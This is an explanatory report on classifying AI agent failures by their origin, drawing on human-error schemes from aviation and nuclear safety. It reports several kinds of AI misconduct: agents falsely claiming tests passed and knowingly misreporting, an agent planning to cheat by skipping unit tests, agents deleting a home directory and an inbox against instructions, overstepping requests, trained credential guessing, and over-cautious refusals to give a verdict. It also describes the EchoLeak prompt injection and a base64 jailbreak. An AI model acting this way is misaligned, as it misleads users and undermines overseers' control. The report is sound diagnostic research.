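# Classifying AI failures by where they arise rather than by how they look

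## What does it mean to classify a failure by its origin?

When an AI system fails, there is usually a visible result, such as a false statement, a deleted file, or a payment to the wrong account. People can classify failures by that result or by origin, meaning the stage of the system's processing at which the failure began. The system may have misread its input, had the right evidence but not used it, or represented the truth internally but reported something else. Accident investigators have long drawn distinctions like these for human error, and AI researchers have started to adapt them. The visible result is much easier to record, but anyone who wants to repair the system needs to know the origin.

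Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to change a function and then run the project's 40 tests. Two tests fail. The agent's closing message says that all tests passed.

A few terms help explain where that sentence could have come from. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model plus software, called scaffolding, that lets it act, usually in a loop. The model writes an instruction, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text. Each of these instructions, such as one to run the tests, is a tool call. The context window is all the text the model can use at a given moment, including the request, its own earlier output and the results of its tool calls. Many models also write out reasoning before or between their actions, and this text is called the chain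 of thought. Activations are the numbers inside the network while it processes an input, and researchers try to read them to learn what the model represents.

The false message could have originated in at least four places. The tool may have cut off the log after a few hundred lines, with both failures further down. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes almost the same case, in which an agent leaves a bug in place because its scaffolding does not show it all the error messages in the terminal. The model may also have received the whole log and misread it. It may have read the two failures correctly but disregarded them. Or it may have taken them into account, reached the right conclusion and reported success anyway.

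| What went wrong | Log in the context window | Model's picture of the log | Model's conclusion | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool cut off the log | no failures visible | no failures | all passed | all passed |
| Model misread the log | two failures | no failures | all passed | all passed |
| Model gave the failures no weight | two failures | two failures | all passed | all passed |
| Model reported success anyway | two failures | two failures | two failed | all passed |

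The developer sees only the last column. Each row goes wrong one stage later than the row above it, and the stages after the break may work perfectly well. A model that receives half a log and finds no failures in it has reasoned correctly from what it had. (If the tool added a notice that it had shortened the output, the case changes. The model then had evidence that the log was incomplete, and a confident "all passed" means it did not use that evidence.)

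A fifth case comes from real agents. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a run in which the agent added an entry to a list, never ran the required test, and replied "All tests passed successfully." Because the test never ran, there was no log to cut off or misread. Something similar happens when the agent has no way to run anything. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the safety report published with the model) describes prompts that ask the model to run a command or read a file without giving it a tool to do so. On this deliberately difficult set, Mythos 5 scored 87% at not inventing the output.

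### Symptom and origin

In 1993 the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel borrowed two words from biology for this distinction. The phenotype of an error is how it appears in behaviour, and the genotype is what produced it. Hollnagel's phenotypes, as listed in Bolton (2017), include starting an action too early or too late. A train driver who brakes late shows the same phenotype whether the driver missed the signal, misjudged the distance or decided to run the light. For AI systems, we can use the plainer words symptom and origin. In the example, the symptom is a false claim of success, and each row of the table gives a possible origin.

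Many measurements of AI agents count symptoms. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studies "false success", which occurs when an agent says a task is complete but the state of the environment shows otherwise. On one benchmark, false success made up 45 to 48% of failures in some task domains and 3% in another. On a second benchmark, the figure was 75.8% among coding agents that made an explicit claim about their status. A buyer can use these rates to judge how far to trust an agent's closing message, but an engineer can't use them to decide what to change, because the definition of false success fits all four rows of the table equally well.

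A more specific symptom can rule out some possible origins. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares an agent's final message with its command log and counts, among other things, runs in which the agent claims that tests passed when it had not run any. A misread test log cannot explain such a claim, because there was no test log. The model may have lost track of what it had done, or it may have kept track and written something else.

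Conventional software faults raise the same problem. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults in the code of agent projects and recorded the type, symptom and root cause of each one separately. Failed authentication requests, for instance, tended to occur with fragile code for renewing expired credentials. The paper also concluded that weak error handling and limited logging often hide the cause, which makes even a simple coding mistake hard to diagnose. Faults inside a neural network are likely to be harder still to diagnose, because an engineer can't read the network line by line like ordinary code.

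### Two meanings of "pipeline"

In this report, a failure's origin is the stage of the run-time pipeline where it arises. The run-time pipeline is the sequence of steps within a single task, in which the system receives input, interprets it, decides, acts and reports. Engineers also use the word "pipeline" for the development process, which runs from collecting data through training to deployment and is over before a user types anything.

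Published schemes often cover both development and run time. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) place each failure at one of five stages. The first, inherited model and training conditions, belongs to development. The other four belong to run time: interpreting the goal, planning, executing, and composing the final response. They assign a failure to the stage where the defect entered if the evidence shows it, and otherwise to the stage where the defect first became observable. Ezell and colleagues separate development and run time more sharply. They put training data, learning methods and scaffolding under "system factors", and errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution under a separate heading for what goes wrong during the task. A third heading covers the circumstances, such as a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it.

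A run-time failure can originate in development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some simulated computer tasks used in training accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that the habit spread to other computer-use tasks. When the model meets a login it has no credentials for and guesses, that run looks like a failure of decision. But the training rewards had made the model inclined to guess, so Anthropic audited every environment in that part of the training mix and removed the affected ones from future training runs. The false test report could have a similar history. If training had rewarded summaries that sounded finished, the model would be more inclined to write them, but each false summary would still go wrong at a particular stage of a particular run.

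### Three categories, and what each one requires

The three rows of the table that concern the model itself correspond to the three main categories. Anyone who places a failure in one of these categories is making a claim about the inside of the system that could turn out to be false.

Input misperception means that the system represents its input incorrectly, so later steps start from a false premise. The test report example qualifies only if the log in the context window shows two failures and the model represents a log without them. A truncated log does not qualify when the model alone is being evaluated, because the model accurately represents the text it received and the tool is at fault. Someone evaluating the whole agent, including its scaffolding, could fairly say that the agent misperceived the test run. Either usage works as long as the investigator specifies which system they mean.

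Ignored evidence means that the system registered the relevant information, or demonstrably could read it, but the information did not change its conclusion or action as it should have. The example fits this definition only if the model would answer "two" when given the same log and asked only how many tests failed, and would have reached the same conclusion in the original run if the log had been clean. Applying the definition also requires judging how much the evidence should have mattered. If both tests were already failing before the agent changed the code, the agent may be right to conclude that its change works, though it is still wrong to write that all tests passed.

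In a knowing misreport, the system's output contradicts what other evidence indicates the system represents as true. The model must have reached the correct conclusion and still represent it while writing the false sentence. The evidence might be a chain of thought that mentions the two failures, or a reading of the activations. Anthropic's September card lists "knowing fabrication" among the issues that its analyses of model internals brought up. The category does not require a wish to deceive anyone. It differs from ignored evidence, in which the model ignores the failures, reaches a wrong conclusion and reports that conclusion faithfully.

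One of these stages can fail while another succeeds, at least in what models write. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, had language models read records of test runs and scored the stated facts separately from the verdict. In one condition, the model Qwen3 stated the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but gave the right verdict in only 32. In the other eight of those 40, it wrongly declined to reach a verdict. This error is over-caution, the opposite of a false success, but it shows that the step from facts to verdict can fail on its own. In a second experiment, all 122 verdicts that models delivered were correct, but 16 responses misstated the facts. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the earlier steps went well. The experiments covered only a handful of tasks, so the proportions mean little.

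A test in Anthropic's June card comes close to the worked example. Anthropic placed recorded coding sessions with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, in a model's context window and asked the model to summarise the work. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time, though Anthropic had picked the sessions because the original model had misled the user in them. Mythos 5 did much better than most of its predecessors and slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8. Since the signs of failure were in the context window, the tool did not cause the dishonest summaries. But Anthropic counts any summary that doesn't volunteer the failure as dishonest, so the score combines misreading, ignoring and knowingly misreporting it. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that there is "no bright line between a model ignoring mistakes and simply missing them".

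Words such as "picture" and "knowing" sound psychological. Ezell and colleagues use categories that also sound psychological to generate hypotheses about an incident, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind. The three categories here can be read the same way. "The model represents two failures" is a claim about activations and about how the model would behave under other conditions, and researchers can at least partly test it.

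Behaviour alone is often consistent with several origins. Investigators can test a proposed origin with an edited replay, in which they change one thing in the record of a run, restart the model from a point in that run, and see whether its behaviour changes. For example, an investigator could restore the missing end of the log and let the agent write its closing message again. If it now reports two failures, the truncation was very probably responsible. Luo and colleagues used replays without edits. They took 190 points in a small model's runs at which submitting the work would have skipped a required check, and gave the record up to each point to four stronger models, four times each. None of the stronger models ever submitted early, so the situation did not force the omission, and the explanation has to include something about the small model.

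### The repair depends on the origin

Li and colleagues use a hypothetical failed tool call to show why a failure's origin matters in practice. The agent may have invented an incorrect argument for the tool, the request may have been valid but the external service down, or the service may have returned a malformed response that the agent had no check to catch. The log may show much the same error each time. Retraining or re-prompting the agent will help with the invented argument but not the outage, which calls for monitoring the service. The malformed response requires changes to both the agent and the service. The classification scheme behind the example comes from 1,593 failure records.

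The false test report also has several possible origins, each with a different fix. If the tool cut off the log, the developer should change what the tool returns, perhaps by putting the number of failures first. If the model misread a long log, a short structured result may be enough. If the model read the failures but gave them no weight, the developer needs to enforce the test results, for example with scaffolding that blocks submission while any test fails. If the model knowingly misreported the results, the same block would stop this false message, but the developer would also have reason to distrust the model's reports on work that no test covers and to examine what its training rewarded.

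An agent's report can also be true when its work is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests and graded every request with tests the agents could not see. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. "All tests passed" is then true of the tests the agent ran, so making the agent more honest would not help. Better information did help, and for two of the models, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of telling the agent only that verification had failed.

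## How do accident investigators classify human error?

Investigators of plane crashes and reactor accidents have the same problem as the developer with the false test report, because different mental failures can lead to the same wrong action. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) complained that lists of omissions, commissions and substitutions grow unwieldy and do not help explain the underlying mechanisms. Norman and later researchers sorted errors by origin instead. They disagreed on how to divide the origins, and the choice of categories affects what an investigator recommends.

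### Actions that nobody intended

Norman defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and examined roughly 1,000 of them. He explained slips in terms of schemas, which are organised units of memory that can each run a piece of skilled behaviour. An intention activates one high-level schema, which activates many smaller ones. Each smaller schema takes effect when it is active enough and the situation matches its conditions well enough, mostly without conscious attention. In Norman's example, a driver sets out from the university for the fish shop, along almost the same route as the drive home. If the schema for the turn-off is not active enough when the car gets there, the driver goes home out of habit.

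Slips can start at three points in this process. A person may misjudge the situation before acting, even though the intention and execution are fine. Norman called this a mode error, and an example is typing text into an editor that is waiting for commands. A schema may also become active when it shouldn't, or fade too early. Someone who had been playing a lot of cards counted pages at a copying machine as "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King". Norman called this a capture error, because a strong habit had captured the behaviour. Lastly, an active schema may fire at the wrong moment or not at all. A runner who was counting steps answered a stranger's "Good morning" with "Thirty-three".

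Norman acknowledged that these categories overlap. For example, one person picked up a ringing office telephone and shouted "Come in" at it. Norman classified this as misjudging the situation but said it could also be a capture error, and thought that most slips have several causes. That should worry anyone who wants to assign every failure a single origin, since investigators often have much less information than Norman, who had tried to record what people were thinking when they slipped.

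### Routine, rules and reasoning

Norman left out errors of decision-making and problem-solving. Jens Rasmussen was more interested in those. He had helped design a control room for a Danish nuclear reactor and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits, as Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts.

*Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (Rasmussen, 1983) distinguishes three levels of performance. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control, like riding a bicycle. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule or procedure, which may come from experience or a manual. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits, and the person has to set an explicit goal, form a plan, and test it against an understanding of how the system works. The boundary between skill-based and rule-based behaviour is blurred and shifts with training, though people can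 generally describe the rules they use but not how they exercise a skill.

An operator can use the same instrument at all three levels. Suppose a meter shows the flow through a pipe with a valve. An operator who continuously adjusts the flow to keep the needle on a mark is using the reading as what Rasmussen called a signal. An operator who sees the needle too high while the valve is closed, and recalibrates the meter because that is the standard response, is using it as a sign. If the needle is still too high afterwards, the operator has no rule left to follow and must use the reading as a symbol, by thinking about what it means physically (perhaps there is a leak).

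Rasmussen used testimony from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to show how hard it can be to move from signs to symbols. A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water, yet a gauge showed a high water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. One operator told Congress that he had taken the high level to mean too much water because he was interpreting the gauge by the emergency procedure. That procedure covered only the accidents its designers had anticipated. Another operator recalled that the crew were "still trying to determine which procedure to go by". They had read the gauge correctly but misunderstood why the level was high, and they kept looking for a rule that did not exist.

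### Reason's sequence of questions

The psychologist James Reason built on Rasmussen's levels and combined them with slips in one sequence of questions. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, gives the first three, and a question about rules completes the scheme:

1. Did the person intend to act? If not, the movement was involuntary, and Reason does not count it as an error.
2. Did the action go as planned? If not, it was a slip (the person did the wrong thing) or a lapse (the person forgot something).
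3. Did the action achieve what the person wanted? If not, the plan was probably inadequate, and the error was a mistake.
4. Did the person knowingly break a rule? If so, the act was a violation.

The answer to the fourth question does not rule out the others. Someone who skips a standard procedure may be making an error and committing a violation at the same time.

A fatal bus crash in Wales in 1982 shows how much the classification depends on knowing the person's intentions. The driver took a double-decker under a low railway bridge, which sheared off the top deck and killed six people. He told the inquest that he had forgotten the bus was a double-decker. He usually drove that route in a single-decker. Without his account, the crash could look like a mistake about the height of the bridge, or even a reckless gamble. Reason classifies it as a strong habit intrusion, which is much the same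 as Norman's capture error, and estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are of this kind.

Rasmussen's levels apply at the third question. A rule-based mistake happens when someone misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one, or fails to apply a good one. Reason's example of misapplying a good rule is a family doctor who misses meningitis in a feverish child during a flu epidemic. The Three Mile Island operators' reading of the gauge fits the same description. A knowledge-based mistake happens in a new situation, where the person has no rule and has to improvise.

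Even a simple omission can have several origins in Reason's account, though they all look the same to an observer. The person may never have planned the step, may have planned it and then forgotten it, may have dropped it while carrying out the sequence, or may have failed to notice it was missing when checking progress.

### Failures above the pilot

Reason also proposed the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when weaknesses in several layers of an organisation line up like the holes in slices of cheese. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, liked the model but pointed out that it left the holes undefined. They drew up a list of these weaknesses from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, then refined it with data from other military services and civil aviation. The resulting system, HFACS, has four levels.

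The lowest level, closest to the crash, covers unsafe acts. These include skill-based errors, decision errors, perceptual errors and two kinds of violation. A routine violation is habitual and the authorities tolerate it, like driving slightly over the speed limit. An exceptional violation is out of character, and management does not condone it. The second level covers preconditions such as fatigue, illness and poor coordination among the crew. The third covers unsafe supervision, which includes assigning badly matched crews and leaving known problems uncorrected. The fourth covers the organisation's budget, climate and procedures.

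Perceptual errors can involve more than misperception. At night over dark, featureless terrain, pilots can feel that they are higher than they are, and some have flown working aircraft into the ground. Shappell and Wiegmann count the pilot's response to the illusion as the error, rather than the illusion itself, because pilots learn to trust their instruments in these conditions. A pilot who crashes this way has both misperceived the height and failed to use an altimeter that shows it. HFACS puts both failures under one heading, so an investigator who needs to know which one to fix has to look further. Reason classifies misperception differently, as a recognition failure, which he counts among the slips and lapses. An example is a train driver who sees a red signal as green after months of meeting a green one there.

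The upper levels change which questions investigators ask. In January 1982 an airliner crashed into the Potomac River after taking off from Washington in icing conditions. The first officer had said that the engine instruments did not look normal, but the captain repeatedly dismissed the warning. Shappell and Wiegmann look beyond the captain's decision to the pairing of the two pilots, since a domineering senior captain and a junior co-pilot are known to communicate badly.

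### Which mental function failed?

Nuclear regulators want to know how likely an operator is to fail before an accident happens. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2021), in *The General Methodology of an Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, set out a method for this called IDHEAS-G. The analyst breaks a necessary action into tasks and asks which of five functions each task needs:

- Detection is noticing cues or gathering information.
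- Understanding is fitting the information together into an account of the situation.
- Decision-making covers choosing, planning and judging between options.
- Action execution is carrying out the decision.
- Interteam coordination is how separate teams work together.

The failure of any one of these functions is a "cognitive failure mode". The NRC divides each function into smaller steps. For detection, the operator has to form an idea of what to look for, pick out the right sources, perceive and recognise the information, verify it, and remember it or pass it on. Analysts use a list of 20 influencing factors, such as time pressure, poor displays and distraction, to help explain why a step might fail.

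NRC (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment*, turns this into a probability. If P_c is the probability that a cognitive failure defeats the action, and P_t is the probability that the action takes longer than the time available, the overall probability of human error is

1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t).

The formula gives the chance that at least one of the two problems occurs, assuming they are independent. For example, if P_c is 2% and P_t is 5%, the result is 6.9%.

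In IDHEAS-G, the fifth function covers only dealings between teams, although NRC's earlier literature review called it "teamwork". When members of one crew fail to check each other's work, the analyst assigns the failure to whichever of the other four functions the crew was performing. IDHEAS also has no separate function for breaking a rule, so a deliberate violation would presumably count as a failure of decision-making.

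### One crash under two schemes

In 1972 an airliner approaching Miami at night crashed into the Florida Everglades. The crew had been busy with an indicator light that turned out to be burnt out. The autopilot's altitude hold had disengaged by accident, and nobody was watching the altitude as the aircraft slowly descended.

Shappell and Wiegmann use this crash as an example of crew resource mismanagement, their term for poor coordination, which belongs to the second level of HFACS. Ideally the crew would have split the work so that at least one of them kept flying the aircraft. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe a crew so fixated on a burnt-out warning light that they miss a fatal descent, and call this a classic skill-based error. The two classifications are consistent because HFACS allows an accident several causes at different levels, but this means the crash has no single error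 type even within one scheme.

An analyst using IDHEAS would start from the task of holding a safe altitude. The crew never noticed the descent, so the failed function is detection, specifically the step of attending to the right source of information. Distraction is the obvious influencing factor. Interteam coordination does not apply, because the cockpit crew was one team. The crash is therefore a detection problem under IDHEAS, although HFACS presents it as a coordination problem.

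Both classifications are valid, but they suggest different remedies. The HFACS label points to training in how crews divide up work, and then to whether the airline provided any. The IDHEAS label points to the cockpit, and to whether the crew would have noticed a louder or better-placed altitude warning. By Reason's definition, however, the event that started the descent was not an error if a crew member knocked the controls and disengaged the altitude hold without meaning to touch them.

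### Matching the remedy to the category

Safety engineers wanted these categories mainly to choose remedies. The table lists four medical examples from Reason and one aviation example from Shappell and Wiegmann, each with the kind of remedy its category suggests.

| Category | Example | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 | Redesign, such as software that queries an unusual dose |
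| Lapse | A nurse gives a dose late | Reminders |
| Rule-based mistake | A physician uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney problems | Training in when each rule applies |
| Knowledge-based mistake | A junior doctor does not know that kidney disease calls for an adjustment | Teaching, or access to someone who knows |
| Violation | A pilot regularly flies into marginal weather without authorisation | Enforcement |

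Three of the medical examples could cause the same overdose, but teaching pharmacology would help only the junior doctor, not the physician who misplaced a decimal point.

The remedy for a violation may lie with someone other than the offender. Shappell and Wiegmann argue that drivers exceed the limit by a few miles per hour because the police let them. When investigators find a routine violation, they should look up the chain of command for whoever was not enforcing the rule. Redesign can also address more than slips. *Ecological Interface Design*, by Vicente and Rasmussen, turns the three levels of performance into principles for control displays. A display should not make operators think harder than the task requires, but it should still support them when they have to reason.

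There is less evidence that choosing remedies this way reduces accidents. *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001) applied HFACS to US airline and commuter accidents from 1990 to 1996. The industry had spent heavily on training in crew coordination and decision-making, yet the share of accidents involving those two problems stayed roughly level. Accidents involving skill-based errors were less common in the last two years studied, but no programme had targeted those errors, so Wiegmann and Shappell could not explain the drop. They suspected that the training had relied too much on single case studies. They may be right, but the figures fit equally well with poor training or with categories too broad to guide it.

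### Do trained coders agree?

A classification is of little use if two investigators put the same error in different categories. Wiegmann and Shappell tested for such disagreement in the same study. They collected the 319 human causes that the official investigators had listed for 119 accidents in which the crew had played a part. An aviation psychologist and a commercially rated pilot then independently classified every cause.

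The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two coders would get by luck. If p_o is the proportion of cases on which they agree and p_e is the proportion expected by chance, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two coders reached 0.71, which counts as "good" by a common convention. For example, two coders would also score 0.71 if they agreed on 80% of cases and chance alone would produce 31% agreement.

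Agreement had been higher in earlier studies of military accidents, and nearly complete in some. Wiegmann and Shappell suggest this was because the military coders often had detailed, privileged information about each accident, and because the HFACS definitions and examples came from military flying. They also report that agreement on commercial accidents improved once coders had checklists and examples from civil aviation.

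The 0.71 is less reassuring than it looks because the people who devised HFACS ran the test themselves, with only two coders. More importantly, the coders only classified causes that official investigators had already listed, and they could not add to the list. Two investigators starting from raw evidence, such as cockpit recordings and wreckage, might disagree about which events to classify even before they chose categories.

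Nuclear analysts have had similar trouble. The NRC cites international tests in which estimates of error probability varied with the method and with the analyst using it, partly because the guidance on how to examine an event was weak. IDHEAS-G asks analysts to document each step so that others can trace where their analyses differ. The NRC reasonably expects this to reduce the differences between analysts, but that is a prediction rather than a measured result.

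### Is "human error" a judgement made in hindsight?

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel object more fundamentally that an error is a judgement investigators make once they know the outcome, rather than something they find in the record of an accident. In hindsight, the altimeter was obviously the instrument that mattered in the Everglades crash. To the crew it was one instrument among many, and the light was the one that seemed to indicate a fault. The researchers want investigators to work out why the crew's actions made sense to them at the time.

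They also think the label ends inquiries too soon. "The crew failed to monitor the altitude" sounds like an explanation, so an investigator may stop there, and calling it a "skill-based error" only makes it sound more scientific. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, though much of their review covers methods for measuring human error. They warn that the term tends to hide how systems really work and fail, and that the usual response is to change the people or their roles.

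The designers of these schemes accept much of this. Shappell and Wiegmann compare blaming an accident on the crew to telling patients that they are "sick", and they added three levels above the unsafe act so that investigators would look for causes beyond it. Reason calls it a bad mistake to treat errors as a moral issue, and warns against assuming that a terrible outcome must have been caused by a terrible blunder. He cites British studies of trains passing red signals, in which a few signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases, which suggested that the problem was badly placed signals more than bad drivers. When NRC's analysts estimate the chance of an error in advance, hindsight can't bias them because there is no outcome yet.

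In principle, the schemes address the problem of stopping too soon by including supervisory and organisational causes. But in Wiegmann and Shappell's study, only 16% of the accidents had any such cause on record, while about 60% had a skill-based error. They acknowledge that supervisory and organisational causes may be rare in commercial aviation, or that investigators may rarely look for them. If investigators aren't looking, adding levels to the coding scheme will not help, because coders can only classify what is in the investigators' reports.

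The criticism about hindsight is harder to answer. To code a violation under HFACS, someone has to decide that the pilot wilfully disregarded a rule, often when the pilot is dead and cannot explain. Shappell and Wiegmann also use loaded wording, calling violations "appalling" and decision errors "honest mistakes". Good agreement between coders doesn't rule out hindsight bias, because two people who read the same finished accident report both know how the flight ended.

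## Which parts of the human scheme carry over to AI models?

Reason's categories depend on facts about people. A slip requires that someone meant to do one thing and did another, and a lapse requires a memory that can fail. Before applying either label to a model, an investigator has to find something in the model that plays the role of the intention or the memory. The table lists the closest candidates.

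| Category | What it assumes about a person | Closest counterpart in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An intention formed before the act, and limited attention during it | A plan written in the chain of thought before a tool call |
| Lapse | A memory that fades | Text that drops out of the context window, or loses its effect as the window fills |
| Rule-based mistake | Stored rules, each with conditions that trigger it | Responses learned in training, triggered by features of the input |
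| Knowledge-based mistake | A new situation, and conscious reasoning about it | Written reasoning about a task unlike anything in training |
| Violation | Knowledge of a rule and a choice to break it | A rule in the context window and a written plan to get round it |

### Slips

A case from August 2026 looks like a slip at first. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted a script to clean up the temporary folders that AI agents leave behind. While testing the script's safeguards, an agent running Claude deleted Guillemot's real home directory, including a week's work. The cause was a "variable collision", in which two parts of a program use the same name for different things.

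The agent was supposed to test a safeguard but deleted the files instead. The computer carried out the command that the model had written. If the model planned that command without checking whether the name was already in use, the plan was faulty and the error was a mistake. To show a slip, in which the action differs from what the model intended, an investigator would need a written plan with the right command, followed by a tool call with a different one.

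The human scheme also assumes that whoever forms an intention carries it out. Here, Claude Fable worked on the script, but Anthropic's software flagged it as risky and switched the agent down to Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8, which ran the test. Any plan Fable had formed could reach Opus 4.8 only as text. This is more like a hospital shift handover than a distracted driver, so the case is at most a possible slip.

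### Lapses

The category of lapse has better support, though the mechanism differs from human forgetting. An agent that works for a long time can fill its context window. The software around it then usually replaces the older text with a summary, which developers call compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it.

This may have happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an AI agent, to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. That had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one she watched the agent "speedrun deleting your inbox", as she put it in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. Yue said the real inbox was big enough to trigger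 compaction, which lost the instruction.

Yue's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that she also told the agent repeatedly to stop, and losing an earlier instruction doesn't explain why it continued after those commands. She had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but wasn't sure she had found them all.

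An experiment gives stronger evidence that compaction can have this effect. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compares agents given the full original context, a summary that kept the user's limits on what the agent could do, or a summary that left those limits out. All five models stayed under control in every run with the full context or the summary that kept the limits, so shortening the context did no measurable harm by itself. Loss of control rose substantially only when the summary omitted the limits.

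Summaries of real work do lose such limits. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines 44 coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. A language model judged that about 81% survived into the next summary. Instructions about how to work and what not to do dropped out about six times as often as specifications of what to build. An agent can recover a lost specification from the code it has already written, but not a lost instruction to ask before acting.

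Developers have some control over what an agent loses, which nobody has over a nurse's memory. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) compares the prompts used to generate these summaries. Anthropic's general prompt covers items such as the current state and next steps, while the prompt in Pi, a coding agent, has a fixed section for constraints and preferences. However, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* also describes rules that vanished even though the prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints.

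People often sense that they have forgotten something, but an agent may get no such hint. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent has little reason to look for what a summary removed if it does not know what that was. Pi at least opens the new context with a notice that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation.

Instructions can also lose influence without being deleted. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes deletion by a summary from a gradual weakening as the conversation grows. Other researchers attribute the weakening to attention being spread over more text. An investigator should keep the two apart, because a weakened instruction is still in the context window and a model that disregards it is ignoring evidence. If a summary deleted the instruction, the fault lies with the summary.

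### Mistakes

To make a rule-based mistake, a model needs something like a rule that it follows in some situations and fails to apply in others. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that some models refuse a harmful request in plain text but comply when the user encodes it in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The refusal works like a learned rule that the encoded request does not trigger, so Reason would call this failing to apply a good rule.

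Rasmussen's boundary between skills and rules is harder to carry over. It relies partly on people being able to describe their rules but not their skills, whereas a model can write a fluent explanation of almost anything it does, and that explanation does not always match the process that produced the answer. Rewording a request without changing its meaning, as the base64 test does, is a better guide than asking the model which rule it followed.

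An incident in 2024 may have been a knowledge-based mistake. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher, asked an agent built on Claude to connect to a desktop computer whose network address he did not know, then forgot about it. The agent made changes that left the computer unusable. It seems to have improvised on an unfamiliar machine without foreseeing the consequences. It also did more than Shlegeris had asked, so an investigator might reasonably classify the failure as overstepping the request instead.

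Reason's category requires that the situation was new to the person. An investigator can find out what a junior doctor was taught, but a model's training text is enormous and usually unpublished, so investigators can rarely tell whether a situation was new to the model. They can instead supply the fact that seems to be missing and run the task again. If the model now succeeds, it probably lacked the fact or had it but didn't apply it. If it still fails, the fault is probably in how it uses the fact.

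### Violations

A violation requires that someone knew the rule. HFACS coders often have to infer this about a pilot who is dead. An AI agent sometimes writes its plan down, which is more direct evidence of intent than most accident investigators ever get. During an evaluation of an OpenAI agent, which Ezell and colleagues also describe, the chain of thought contained a strategy for cheating by skipping unit tests (small automatic checks on code).

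A chain of thought that contains no such plan is less useful, because it doesn't rule out a violation. Ezell and colleagues report that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide the undesirable behaviour. Timing can help to exclude a lapse. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* describes runs in which agents began exploiting flaws in their scoring before the first compaction, so an instruction lost in compaction could not explain why they started.

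HFACS also has a category for routine violations, which the authorities tolerate. The credential guessing that Anthropic traced to its training tasks is a close parallel, because the training had rewarded it. In both cases, the remedy starts with whoever rewarded or tolerated the behaviour.

### Classifying by function

Ezell and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by building on the nuclear scheme, which classifies errors by the function that failed, with little regard to what the operator intended. Their four kinds of cognitive error correspond to the first four functions in IDHEAS-G. The fifth, coordination between teams, does not apply in a scheme for a single agent.

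They illustrate the four with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website:

- In an observation error, it overlooks an existing part of the code and plans to build a duplicate.
- In an understanding error, it misunderstands what a subscription is and does not see that customers need billing every month.
- In a decision-making error, it builds its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available.
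- In an action execution error, it leaves out the code for handling failed payments.

The other two headings of their framework cover the causes of these errors. System factors, such as training, scaffolding and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors, such as an ambiguous request or a broken tool, are specific to the task. For example, a support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders may reason soundly but still give generic advice because the order database is temporarily rejecting its requests.

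System factors can be hard to identify, even for the developer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause it. Nobody could have identified such a cause from the log of a single conversation.

Ezell and colleagues do not assume that agents have human-like minds. They define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour. This definition makes their scheme easier to apply to a model, but it blurs some distinctions in Reason's scheme. They class both forgetting a goal and choosing the wrong one as decision-making errors, and they have no separate heading for deliberate rule-breaking.

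The EchoLeak case study shows that identifying the failed function still requires evidence from inside the system. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal private data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

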